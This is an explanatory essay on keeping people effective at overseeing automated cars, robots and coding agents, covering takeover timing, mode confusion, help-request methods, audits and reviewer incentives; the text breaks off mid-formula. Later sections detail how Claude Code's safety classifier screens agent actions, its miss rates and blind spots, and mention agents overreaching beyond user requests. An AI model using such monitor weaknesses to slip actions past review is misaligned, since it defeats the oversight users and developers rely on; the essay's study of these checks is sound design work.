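Drivers who take over in time may still steer badly for a while. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed how 37 people drove on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds after either kind of handover, then many large ones. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1,250 metres in 40 seconds.

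Drivers looked at the road more steadily after regular handovers than after irregular ones. Merat and colleagues attribute this to predictability, but the irregular handovers also happened when drivers were distracted, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Drivers may regain steady control much sooner on real roads. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) cites a study on public roads in which drivers had stabilised within five seconds. A car therefore need not give every driver 40 seconds, especially if the driver only has to brake. But when possible, it should hand over on a straight, quiet stretch rather than just before a sharp bend.

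### Warned and unwarned drivers

About a third of the drivers crashed in Pipkorn's test-track experiment, which gave them no warning. Her thesis also reports a second experiment, in which the car prompted drivers to take over before the hazard came into view. All of them took control and none crashed.

In this second experiment, described by Pipkorn and colleagues, seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a mounted tablet while the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The takeover request came with a sound, a message and a tug of the seat belt. Five to seven seconds later, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal traffic cones laid out like road works. The drivers had 9 to 11 seconds between the request and the first cone.

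The drivers began to steer around the cones at least as early as when driving manually, though they drove slightly faster and accelerated a little harder. Whether the automation had been on for 4.5 or 14 minutes made no clear difference. The warning gave them time to stop playing, look up and take the wheel before they had to deal with the cones.

The warning may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments' results. The unwarned drivers met an unexpected object, while the warned drivers had already driven through the cones twice by hand. The cones also allowed a gentle manoeuvre. Seeing no crashes among only 17 people is consistent with a true crash rate as high as about 16%.

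In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) came closer to isolating the effect of timing by comparing requests for help that the car issued 18 or 9 seconds before a possible collision. The scenario again involved a vehicle ahead that moved out of the lane. They concluded that earlier requests enable safer responses.

The car can also alert the driver to watch the road before it requests a takeover. Lu tested this with 41 people in a simulator. Twelve seconds before reaching a pedestrian crossing, the car asked the driver to watch the road. If pedestrians then crossed, it issued a takeover request five seconds before it would have hit them. Drivers handled these takeovers better than takeovers without the earlier request, and they reported a lower workload and more trust in the car. If no pedestrian appears, the driver loses only a few seconds of reading. But drivers could learn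 to ignore the requests if too many are needless.

### The car has to know its limits

None of this helps if the car doesn't recognise that it is about to fail. The Uber car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025), testers drove two cars into situations that the cars' lane control could not handle. One car gave an average of 0.56 seconds of warning before it left the lane, and the other gave 0.47. The fastest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found was 0.69 seconds, which is longer than either warning.

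To give the driver ten seconds to take over, a car travelling at 120 km/h has to recognise the problem from 333 metres away. It can use a map to find where a motorway ends, but a lorry ahead may hide a fallen load. Pipkorn described a draft United Nations rule for low-speed automated lane keeping that required the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver before starting a manoeuvre to minimise risk. She pointed out that this assumes the car can detect the problem more than ten seconds ahead.

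Suppose a Level 3 car recognises 95% of its failures in time and its drivers handle 99% of those. Suppose also that nobody catches the other 5%, because the drivers are reading. The catch rate q is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. Giving the drivers enough extra time to raise their success rate to 99.8% would add less than one percentage point to q. Recognising 98% of failures instead of 95% would add about three. With these invented figures, improving the car's self-monitoring raises q more than giving the driver extra seconds.

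A more reliable car isn't necessarily better at detecting its own failures. Engineers may first fix the failures the car already recognises, since those are the ones it records. The remaining failures would be rarer but more likely to come without warning.

### Robots and software agents can often wait

One can infer from the driving experiments that a designer should remove the deadline for taking over wherever possible, though the experiments didn't test robots or software agents. A car at 120 km/h can't pause while its driver works out what is happening, but a warehouse arm can often stop with the parcel in its grip, and a coding agent can wait before it runs a command. The person can then take 40 seconds, or an hour, to understand the problem.

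A pause is safe only at certain points. A robot arm that stops above a moving conveyor may cause a collision, and an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable. The designer therefore has to choose stopping points in advance, ideally just before a step that nobody can undo.

Making an action reversible also gives people more time. If an agent moves files to a recovery folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, its user has those 30 days to restore any that it shouldn't have removed. Some actions can't be reversed, such as publishing a password, so the agent should wait for approval before publishing anything that might contain one.

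Waiting also slows the work. If a robot arm stops 20 times an hour and the operator needs 30 seconds each time, the arm loses ten minutes of every hour. The operator will be tempted to clear the stops without looking, so it matters how a system decides when to ask. If nobody answers, an agent should leave the action undone, just as a car can pull over by itself when the driver doesn't take over.

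Giving people more time also doesn't ensure that they use it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though an approval prompt doesn't create the time pressure that an approaching obstacle does.

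## Making clear who is in control

A person can have plenty of time, pay close attention and still intervene wrongly because they misjudge what the system is doing. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what a system is controlling or which rules it is following. It can arise in at least three ways:

- **Not knowing the current mode.** A driver thinks that lane keeping is on, but it never switched on.
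- **Not knowing what the mode does.** A driver knows that lane keeping is on, but wrongly expects it to steer around a fallen load.
- **Missing an automatic change.** Lane keeping was on, but it switched itself off where the lane markings had faded.

A clearer display could help a driver who wrongly thinks lane keeping is on, but not one who knows it is on and expects too much of it. Some of the Volvo drivers who watched the road and still hit a rubbish bag probably had the second problem, since they had expected the car to deal with the bag.

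### Sarter and Woods's account of mode errors

In the classic analysis of cockpits, Sarter and Woods (1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*) describe a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. The error occurs only when the user has lost track of the mode and the machine responds to the same input differently in different modes. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, therefore treats it as a joint breakdown of person and machine.

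Researchers first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. Sarter and Woods argued that this description no longer fit cockpit automation. Pilots had at least five methods of changing altitude, each with its own rules. The flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing, could also change mode by itself when it reached a preset altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe state. A pilot who is confused about the mode may therefore do damage simply by failing to act.

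Their example of an indirect change is the 1990 crash at Bangalore. The aircraft was in a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the automation ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. One of the three ways to activate this mode was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Sarter and Woods believe the pilot did this without realising how close the aircraft was to that target. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

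Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with several unexpected events. When the pilots had to abort a take-off, 65% (95% interval about 43% to 82%) didn't realise that the autothrottle was still controlling the engines' thrust, so they didn't disconnect it. A few could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but didn't use it in time. Only four pilots managed the automation without any mistakes, and one of them followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

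The aborted take-off was a partial override, in which a person takes back part of the control while another function stays active. A driver could face the same problem in a car where turning the wheel switches off the steering assistance but leaves cruise control on. The driver believes they have taken over, and then the car accelerates. A driver has fewer functions to keep track of than a pilot, so the 65% figure can't be applied to cars, but it shows that trained professionals can overlook a function that is still running.

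### The crash near Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

The pilots could give the autopilot either an angle of descent or a vertical speed. They set both with the same knob, and both appeared in the same window. The approach required an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in vertical-speed mode the digits "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The letters that identified the mode were about a third the size of the digits.

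The flight recorders didn't store which mode was active, so the Commission simulated the descent in each mode. In angle mode, even the steepest possible setting, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent rate of only about 3,050 feet per minute. Vertical-speed mode matched the recorded flight much better, and the Commission concluded that it was "almost certainly" active.

Nobody could establish what the pilots believed. The Commission kept three explanations:

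| Explanation | What the pilots would have believed | Commission's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| They forgot to change mode or pressed the wrong button | The autopilot was in angle mode | Quite probable |
| The captain dialled "33" mechanically, remembering the 3.3 from his briefing | The autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, as it was | Quite probable |
| The mode button failed, or the equipment corrupted the chosen value | They had made the correct selection | Not very probable |

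Only the first explanation is mode confusion in the strict sense. In the second, the captain knew the mode but entered the wrong value for it. The crash is therefore good evidence that the controls made a dangerous mistake easy, but it is not a proven case of mode confusion.

Whichever explanation is right, the pilots failed to correct the descent during the minute or so before impact. About 40 seconds before the crash, the vertical speed indicator turned amber. Its scale ended at 2,000 feet per minute. Beyond that, it showed the rate as two digits, in hundreds of feet per minute, so it would have settled at "33", which was similar to the number the crew had planned to use.

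Twelve seconds later, the captain extended the airbrakes because the airspeed was rising. This was a sensible way to slow the aircraft, but the autopilot kept it descending at the same rate. With 16 seconds left, he said, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend". The co-pilot was reporting their sideways position at the time, and neither pilot stopped the descent.

The pilots were busy. They had turned too tightly and were trying to line up with the runway while preparing the aircraft to land. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) also lists poor cross-checking between the pilots, a late change of plan and the lack of a ground-proximity warning system among the contributing factors. A better mode display alone might not have saved them.

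The captain had flown the A320 for only 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), so long experience of a reliable aircraft had not made this crew complacent. The Commission nevertheless thought they had come to trust the autopilot almost completely to do what they had asked, or what they thought they had asked.

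### Confusing partial and conditional automation

A Level 2 driver must watch the road, while a Level 3 driver can look away until the car prompts them to take over. But the car may drive the same way at both levels. *From Driver to Supervisor* (2023) describes a test-track experiment in which researchers told participants either that they had to supervise constantly or that they could relax until the car prompted them to take over. The car followed the same path at the same speed in both conditions, except that the researchers made it leave its lane once when participants were meant to be supervising. Six participants missed this error.

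Those six may have been inattentive rather than confused, since the researchers had told them to supervise. The experiment is more useful for showing why confusion is possible. A driver who forgets which level is active can't tell from how the car moves, because the levels differ in who is responsible for watching the road.

A driver who treats Level 2 as Level 3 makes a much more dangerous mistake than one who does the reverse, because nobody is watching the road. Treating Level 3 as Level 2 only means the driver watches the road unnecessarily.

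Experts seem to err on the safe side by monitoring the road even when they don't have to. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) studied eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners. The assessors sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a professional driver hidden in front imitated a Level 3 system in traffic jams. The assessors didn't have to watch the road, but they mostly did, and they kept checking the mirrors. One described a quick, almost unconscious check: "am I driving myself or is it on?"

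Even so, one assessor pressed the takeover buttons while the screen was still changing and thought the system hadn't responded. Several assessors didn't understand why the car had asked them to take over, and looked for a hazard they might have missed.

These assessors were experts in driving but not experienced users of the system, and ordinary drivers may well behave differently. One assessor attributed his alertness to his profession, and another said that most drivers would check their mirrors less. They were also thinking aloud, which probably kept them engaged. The car issued 84 takeover requests in about 9.7 hours of driving, roughly one every seven minutes. A more reliable system would remind its user of who was driving far less often.

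Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite a 2025 road study by Kim and colleagues, which found that drivers experienced mode confusion after leaving Level 3 automation. A car that switches from Level 3 to Level 2 may therefore be harder to supervise than one that returns full control to the driver, because it keeps steering while the driver's duties change.

### Why reliability preserves mistaken beliefs

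People usually discover they have misunderstood a system when it does something they didn't expect. Sarter and Woods point out that well-engineered automation works well in routine situations, so gaps in a person's understanding appear only in unusual ones, which any one person seldom encounters.

Suppose a driver wrongly believes that the car can handle a certain kind of roadworks. If this limit shows up on one drive in 20, the driver has an 8% chance of completing 50 drives without finding out. If better software reduces that to one drive in 500, the chance rises to 90%. The figures are invented, but they show how an improvement can leave most users with the same mistaken belief for months, and they may first discover the mistake in an emergency.

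Drivers can also learn to trust a car too much when it recovers safely by itself, as may have happened when the test-track Volvo drifted out of its lane and returned. A brief message saying that the car had reached its limit would make such an event more informative.

### Saved rules in coding agents

The user of a coding agent can also lose track of who is checking what. Claude Code lets people save rules that allow certain commands to run without asking them first. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had saved such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules about as broad, such as one allowing anything that runs through Python. An agent with permission to run Python can do almost anything, since it can write a program to delete files or send data elsewhere.

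A person who saved such a rule weeks ago may still answer every prompt carefully and think they review every action, when most actions no longer reach them. The prompts that do appear can strengthen this belief. At Strasbourg, the Commission noted that a pilot who pressed the wrong button would have had to notice that an expected change had not happened. Likewise, a developer who has forgotten the rule has to notice that no prompt has appeared, which could also mean that the agent has done nothing risky.

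The comparison with cockpits is an inference, because Anthropic's data count saved rules and don't measure what users believe. Many people save broad rules for convenience and may know exactly what they have given up. The same is probably true of many users in the 25% of interactive sessions that started in the mode that bypasses all permission prompts. The figures therefore show only how many people could be confused.

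Claude Code's automatic mode, in which an AI classifier checks risky actions, reduces one danger but adds another set of rules to understand. The mode ignores the broad saved rules, so Python commands go to the classifier. But those rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode. A cautious developer might switch to manual approval before delicate work, expecting closer control, and thereby let Python commands run with neither a prompt nor a classifier check.

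Even in automatic mode, the classifier doesn't check every action. Anthropic explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, partly because developers can review the edits later. This is a reasonable choice, but a user who thinks the classifier approves every edit misunderstands the mode.

Claude Code can also switch back to manual approval by itself after repeated blocks. The new prompts make this change fairly easy to notice. A switch away from manual approval is easier to miss, because the only sign may be that the prompts stop.

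### Designing clearer control

The simplest remedy Sarter and Woods propose is to reduce the number and complexity of modes. Designers often resist this because each mode suits some customer or situation. If the modes have to stay, the display should clearly show what the system is doing now and what it will do next.

After Strasbourg, French authorities first warned airlines about confusing the two descent modes and asked them to check their procedures and their crews' knowledge (Commission of Investigation, *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*, 1993). But the Commission doubted that any amount of training could rule out another lapse in cross-checking. Its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) therefore asked for the pilots' main display to show the chosen descent value, and for the autopilot's control panel to show it in unambiguous units.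 Clear units make a pilot less likely to read 3,300 feet per minute as 3.3 degrees.

A coding agent could tell the user what a rule does instead of showing its name. "Python programs can change or delete your files without asking" is clearer than a line of code in a settings file. The agent could show this message when a session starts and whenever a mode change brings back an old rule. Saved rules could also expire after a few weeks unless the user renews them.

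Sarter and Woods suggest signalling automatic changes with sounds or vibrations, since the person's eyes are often busy, and showing a visual history of what the automation has done. They are more doubtful about having the machine block or question mistaken commands. The machine would have to infer what the person intended or else question almost every action. A coding agent that questioned almost every action would bring back the approval fatigue that automatic mode was meant to end.

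Designers face a harder choice when a driver overrides only one function. Switching everything off makes it clear that the person is in control, but a driver who makes a small steering correction may not want the car to slow down as well. If a designer leaves the other function on, the car should tell the driver immediately, for example with the spoken message "Speed control still on".

### Stopping a session to ask who controls what

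A company can test for mode confusion by pausing a simulator or coding session at an unexpected moment, hiding the display and asking the person what the system is doing. It then compares the answers with the system's log.

| Possible gap | Question for a driver | Question for a coding agent's user |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Who is steering, and who is controlling the speed? | Who or what is checking the agent's commands? |
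| What the mode does | Will the car brake for a box in the road? | Which of these five commands would run without asking you? |
| Automatic change | What has the car switched on or off in the last minute? | Has the way commands get approved changed since you started? |

Some pauses should come just after an automatic change or a partial override, when confusion is most likely. The company should also ask how sure people are, because someone who is wrong and certain has no reason to check the display. It also has to allow for guessing, because if 80% of people answer a two-choice question correctly, perhaps only 60% knew the answer and half of the others guessed right.

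Frequent questions would prompt people to watch the mode more closely than usual, so each person should get only a few. Participants should include people who have used the system for months with their own saved rules and new users with default settings.

A small test can find common confusions but not rule out rare ones. Before regulators approved the A320, crews made 50 real and 20 simulated flights to test crew workload, and the observers found no mode misunderstandings that they blamed on the cockpit's design. With no cases in 70 flights, the true rate could still have been as high as about 4% per flight. The Commission later estimated that about once in 100,000 flying hours, a crew made a mode error of the Strasbourg kind and did not notice it for some time. It also noted that such errors were fairly common in training, so a company can learn a lot with little effort by recording the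 mistakes of new users.

The test should also check whether people act on what they know, because some of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied could explain the modes but didn't use that knowledge during the aborted take-off. After some of the pauses, the tester should restart the session and give the person a reason to take over. A driver passes by regaining control of both steering and speed, and a developer passes by stopping a harmful Python command that a saved rule would otherwise allow.

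## Choosing which decisions reach a person

When a system makes more decisions than one person can check carefully, somebody has to choose which ones the person sees. A company can let the person decide when to step in, build the system to ask for help, or have an automated reviewer handle routine cases and pass on the rest.

| Arrangement | What the person must do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides | Watch everything the system does | Attention lapses, and one person can't watch many systems |
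| The system asks | Respond to requests, often in the middle of other work | The system doesn't ask about an error, or asks so often that the person stops taking requests seriously |
| An automated reviewer filters | Judge the cases it passes on | It lets an error through, or passes on so many sound actions that the person tires |

The driver of a Level 2 car decides when to step in, while a Level 3 car issues a takeover request when it needs the driver. Similarly, a person who relies on a system's requests for review can't correct an error that the system doesn't flag.

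### How robots learned to ask

Robots that ask for help grew out of imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy an expert's actions. In a standard method called DAgger, the expert has to supply the right action for every situation the learning robot gets into, which soon exhausts a human expert. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger to reduce this work:

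1. An expert drives, and a neural network learns to copy the steering.
2. A second network learns to predict from the camera image whether the first network's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount.
3. The car drives itself until the second network predicts a large difference, and then the expert takes over.
4. The expert's actions in those situations join the training data, and both networks train again.

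In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer answers from the expert than DAgger did. But the expert was a computer program, so the experiment didn't test human attention.

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to request help and to take control back, so control can pass back and forth repeatedly. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two thresholds. The robot requests help when the predicted difference between its action and the person's is high. While the person has control, the robot can measure the actual difference, and it takes control back only when that difference falls below a lower threshold.

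One definition of the burden on the person is L × C + D, where C is the number of switches of control, L is the time each switch takes, measured in actions, and D is the number of actions the person performs. Suppose a switch takes as long as five actions, and each intervention requires two switches, one to the person and one back. Ten interventions of two actions each then create a burden of 5 × 20 + 20 = 120, while two interventions of ten actions each create a burden of 5 × 4 + 20 = 40.

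In a test with a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a cloth, LazyDAgger's rule succeeded in eight of ten trials and SafeDAgger's in two. LazyDAgger also switched control between the robot and the person 21 times, compared with 53 for SafeDAgger. In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the robot kept control even though its action was very different from what the person would have done.

Disagreement is also a poor measure of danger. A gripper can take many routes through empty space, but a small deviation matters when it is closing on an object. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues therefore had the robot ask for other reasons:

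- **Novelty.** Several networks, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations, propose an action. If their proposals vary widely, the situation is probably unfamiliar.
- **Risk.** Another network estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position. The lower the chance, the higher the risk.

The robot hands control to a person when either measure exceeds its threshold. The operator chooses a target rate, such as 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold so that 1% of earlier steps would have exceeded it. The robot takes control back when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is lower than usual.

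Because each measure has its own threshold, the total can exceed the budget. When a simulated robot threaded a ring over a peg, a 1% budget led to requests on nearly 2% of steps. The budget also doesn't shrink as the robot improves. If the operator resets the thresholds after every update, the robot will keep asking about its riskiest 1% of steps even when nearly all of those steps are safe.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. In one condition, they watched all three and decided when to step in. In the other conditions, they played a card-matching game and helped when a robot asked.

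| Who starts the intervention | Robot tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 5.1 | 10.6 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people completed almost twice as many robot tasks as when they watched full-time, while also playing a game. They did worse with SafeDAgger, which asked for help often, than when they watched full-time. So asking for help is useful only if the robot does it at the right moments.

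Watching worked much better with a single robot. When a person could step in after training, the robot completed all 20 trials, whether the person decided when to help or ThriftyDAgger asked for help. It completed 17 with SafeDAgger and 11 with LazyDAgger. The case for having robots ask for help is therefore strongest when one person supervises several of them or has to watch for longer than these short experiments lasted.

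### AutoIntervene and UniIntervene++

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), a more recent method, compares a robot's camera images and planned movements with those from successful demonstrations. The robot asks for help when either match is poor on two checks in a row. Tang and Zhi set the thresholds for a poor match using six successful demonstrations kept out of the training data. While the person has control, the software compares the situation with every stage of the task, so the robot can resume from wherever the person stops.

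AutoIntervene was tested on nine tasks with a real two-armed robot, including folding towels, sorting wooden plants and packing a box with a lid. The table shows average results for the seven main tasks. The two intervention methods each had two rounds of practice and retraining.

| Training | Success without help | Extra time a person spent in control, per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
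| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Person decided when to step in | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| AutoIntervene asked | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

These results measure how well the robot learned, not how many errors people caught. Tang and Zhi tested the requests for help separately by moving the box 5 cm in ten trials and leaving it alone in ten others. AutoIntervene triggered a request after every failed grasp and raised no false alarms. LazyDAgger's rule, adapted to the same robot, caught 40% of the failures and raised false alarms in 80% of the undisturbed trials. AutoIntervene's result is encouraging, but the test used only one kind of disturbance, and catching ten failures out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 69%.

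In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the need for human help while a robot learns by trial and error. A scheduler chooses whether to let the robot act alone, steer it back towards a demonstrated path, or run a scripted program for the task. A person can still take over for safety.

The researchers used five real tasks: moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They compared UniIntervene++ with HIL-SERL, in which a person supplies the corrections, and with two systems that automate some of those corrections. AutoSERL works from a single demonstration, and UniIntervene uses recovery behaviour learned in advance.

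| System | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The robot still received help on 56% of training steps, counting automated assistance. A person controlled it on 0.8% of steps, but that figure doesn't measure how much attention people gave, because somebody had to be ready to stop unsafe movements. Lin and colleagues don't report how long people spent watching. If a person has to notice unsafe movements unprompted, they are again watching for rare events.

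UniIntervene++ also periodically withholds automated help to test what the robot can do alone. Otherwise, the scheduler might keep choosing help that works without ever detecting that the robot no longer needs it. Each test measures whether the robot makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far, and the unassisted periods lengthen after the robot passes repeatedly. In the ring task, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. The experiments didn't isolate how much the unassisted periods contributed.

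### Claude Code's two-stage reviewer

The AI classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode has two stages. The first is fast, produces only a yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence them.

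Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user asked for.

| | Benign actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some overreaching actions that the first stage had flagged. After a block, the agent receives the reason for it and looks for a safer approach, so most blocks never reach a person.

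Suppose a company instead sent every flagged action to a person, and one action in 10,000 was bad. About one flagged action in 900 would be bad with the first stage alone, and about one in 50 with both stages. An automated reviewer can therefore make errors much more common in the work a person sees, which should weaken the prevalence effect. But nobody sees the errors the classifier misses.

The classifier missed 11% of the 1,053 commands planted in a later test, compared with 17% earlier, but the planted commands were plainly dangerous. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

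Anthropic also strengthened the classifier after announcing a preview in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), so the two tests may have used different versions. Chance could explain the gap too, since there were only 52 real cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous cases, partly because the classifier doesn't check some file edits.

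### When sending fewer decisions catches more errors

If a classifier is unsure about many actions, it may seem safest to send them all to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how this could backfire. Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions by hand, most of them chosen to be difficult, and counted 83 as dangerous. An AI model or a fixed rule gave each action a risk score, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

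r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at 65 reviews.

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
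|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. Sending fewer actions helped only because Turan assumed that each extra review makes the reviewer worse. If reviewers never tired, sending every action would be safest. Anthropic's human testers also caught less as sessions went on, but they started at about 17%, compared with 100% in Turan's simulation. Two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, so the results show little about reviewing a reliable agent.

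The model is still useful for thinking about how a needless review weakens later ones. Suppose the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action has fallen to 80%, and ten more dangerous actions will reach them. One extra review lowers the chance of catching each of those ten by two percentage points, so the reviewer will catch 0.2 fewer on average. The extra review itself adds 0.8 catches on average if the action is dangerous and none if it is sound. It is therefore worthwhile only if the action has more than a 25% chance of being dangerous, assuming all dangerous actions are equally harmful.

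Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from FALCON, which Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) described in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. FALCON assigns each image in a series to an AI model or a person for classification, based on the image and how many the person has already classified. It also keeps the person's share of the work within set limits. The simulated person warms up and then tires. In one version, their accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%.

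FALCON was more accurate than methods that assumed constant human accuracy when the same share of images went to the person. It also worked on fatigue patterns it hadn't trained on. But the people in its tests were simulated too. They made mistakes at random, equally often on easy and hard images, and never recovered from fatigue during a session. The results support accounting for fatigue if a company knows roughly how its reviewers tire, which it would have to measure with planted errors.

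### Errors the system is confident about

A system that requests human help only when it is unsure never requests it for its confident errors. LazyDAgger's two failures in the cloth task were confident errors. AutoIntervene had the same weakness when Tang and Zhi removed its comparison of camera images. The robot never requested help after the box moved, because its planned movements still looked normal.

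In another test, the researchers lowered an object without visibly changing the scene, so the robot's grasp failed. A version of AutoIntervene that didn't track progress through the task asked for help in only 30% of trials and could keep repeating the failed grasp. The full version asked every time. Using several kinds of evidence can therefore expose some confident errors, but the designer has to anticipate which evidence will matter.

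Software agents can also overlook available evidence of an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves, but the results suggest that many errors would never lead to a request for help.

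Feedback from people can make this worse. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) describes a system that stops a robot and alerts a person to help when it predicts failure. If the person marks the alert as a false alarm, the system becomes less likely to stop the robot. If the person has to stop the robot without an alert, the system becomes more likely to stop it. This works while someone is watching the robot continuously. But if the person watches only when alerted, the system gets feedback on its false alarms and not on its missed failures, so it will send fewer and fewer alerts.

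As with cars, engineers may first fix the errors that the system already reports, so a drop in requests does not prove that the system has become safer.

A company can require a person to review certain actions however confident the system is, though such rules cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, the classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

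### Random audits alongside requests

To find confident errors that nobody anticipated, a company can also send people a random sample of the actions the system didn't ask about. If reviewers audit a share s of these actions and find k errors, and they typically catch a share c of the errors they see, then the estimated number of errors among all these actions is k/(s × c).

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions without asking, and the company audits 1% of them. Reviewers find three errors, and tests with planted errors show that reviewers catch about 60% of errors. The company can then estimate that the agent made 3/(0.01 × 0.6) = 500 errors. Because reviewers found only three, the 95% interval runs from roughly 100 to 1,500. Still, the company knows that the agent makes errors it doesn't raise, and it has three examples to investigate.

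Audits prevent few errors directly, since a 1% audit leaves unchecked 99% of the actions the AI takes without asking. They also take a lot of reviewing to find an error when errors are very rare, because most samples contain none.

The company can get more from the same effort by auditing dangerous kinds of action more often. It might check 20% of deletions and 0.1% of file reads. To estimate the total number of errors, it would count each error found among the deletions as five and each one found among the file reads as 1,000, then adjust for the errors reviewers miss. Every kind of action needs some chance of an audit, or its errors will be missing from the estimate.

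If reviewers can tell which actions are audits, they may skim them, because nearly all will be sound. The company should mix audits with requests and hide which is which, at least until the reviewer has made a first judgement. Audits also leave reviewers less attention for requests. Someone who can do 100 careful reviews a day might do 80 requests and 20 audits, with more audits after an update, when the system may have begun making new kinds of confident errors.

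## Keeping reviewers attentive with planted errors, feedback and pay

Choosing the right decisions for human review achieves little if reviewers approve them without reading them. Paying reviewers for good results gives them little reason to read when the AI is nearly always right, because the results will usually be good anyway.

### Why paying for accuracy gets more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton, they found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon said the price of motivating people to inspect the AI's work "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". A rational company may then delay using a better AI, use it without review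 and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e, from 0 to 1, for each task. More effort is more burdensome for the reviewer but raises the catch rate q. The company can't observe effort, so it bases pay on whether the final outputs are correct.

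Suppose that the catch rate equals the effort (q = e) and that effort costs the reviewer e²/2. If the company pays R for each correct output, the reviewer's expected gain per task is

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

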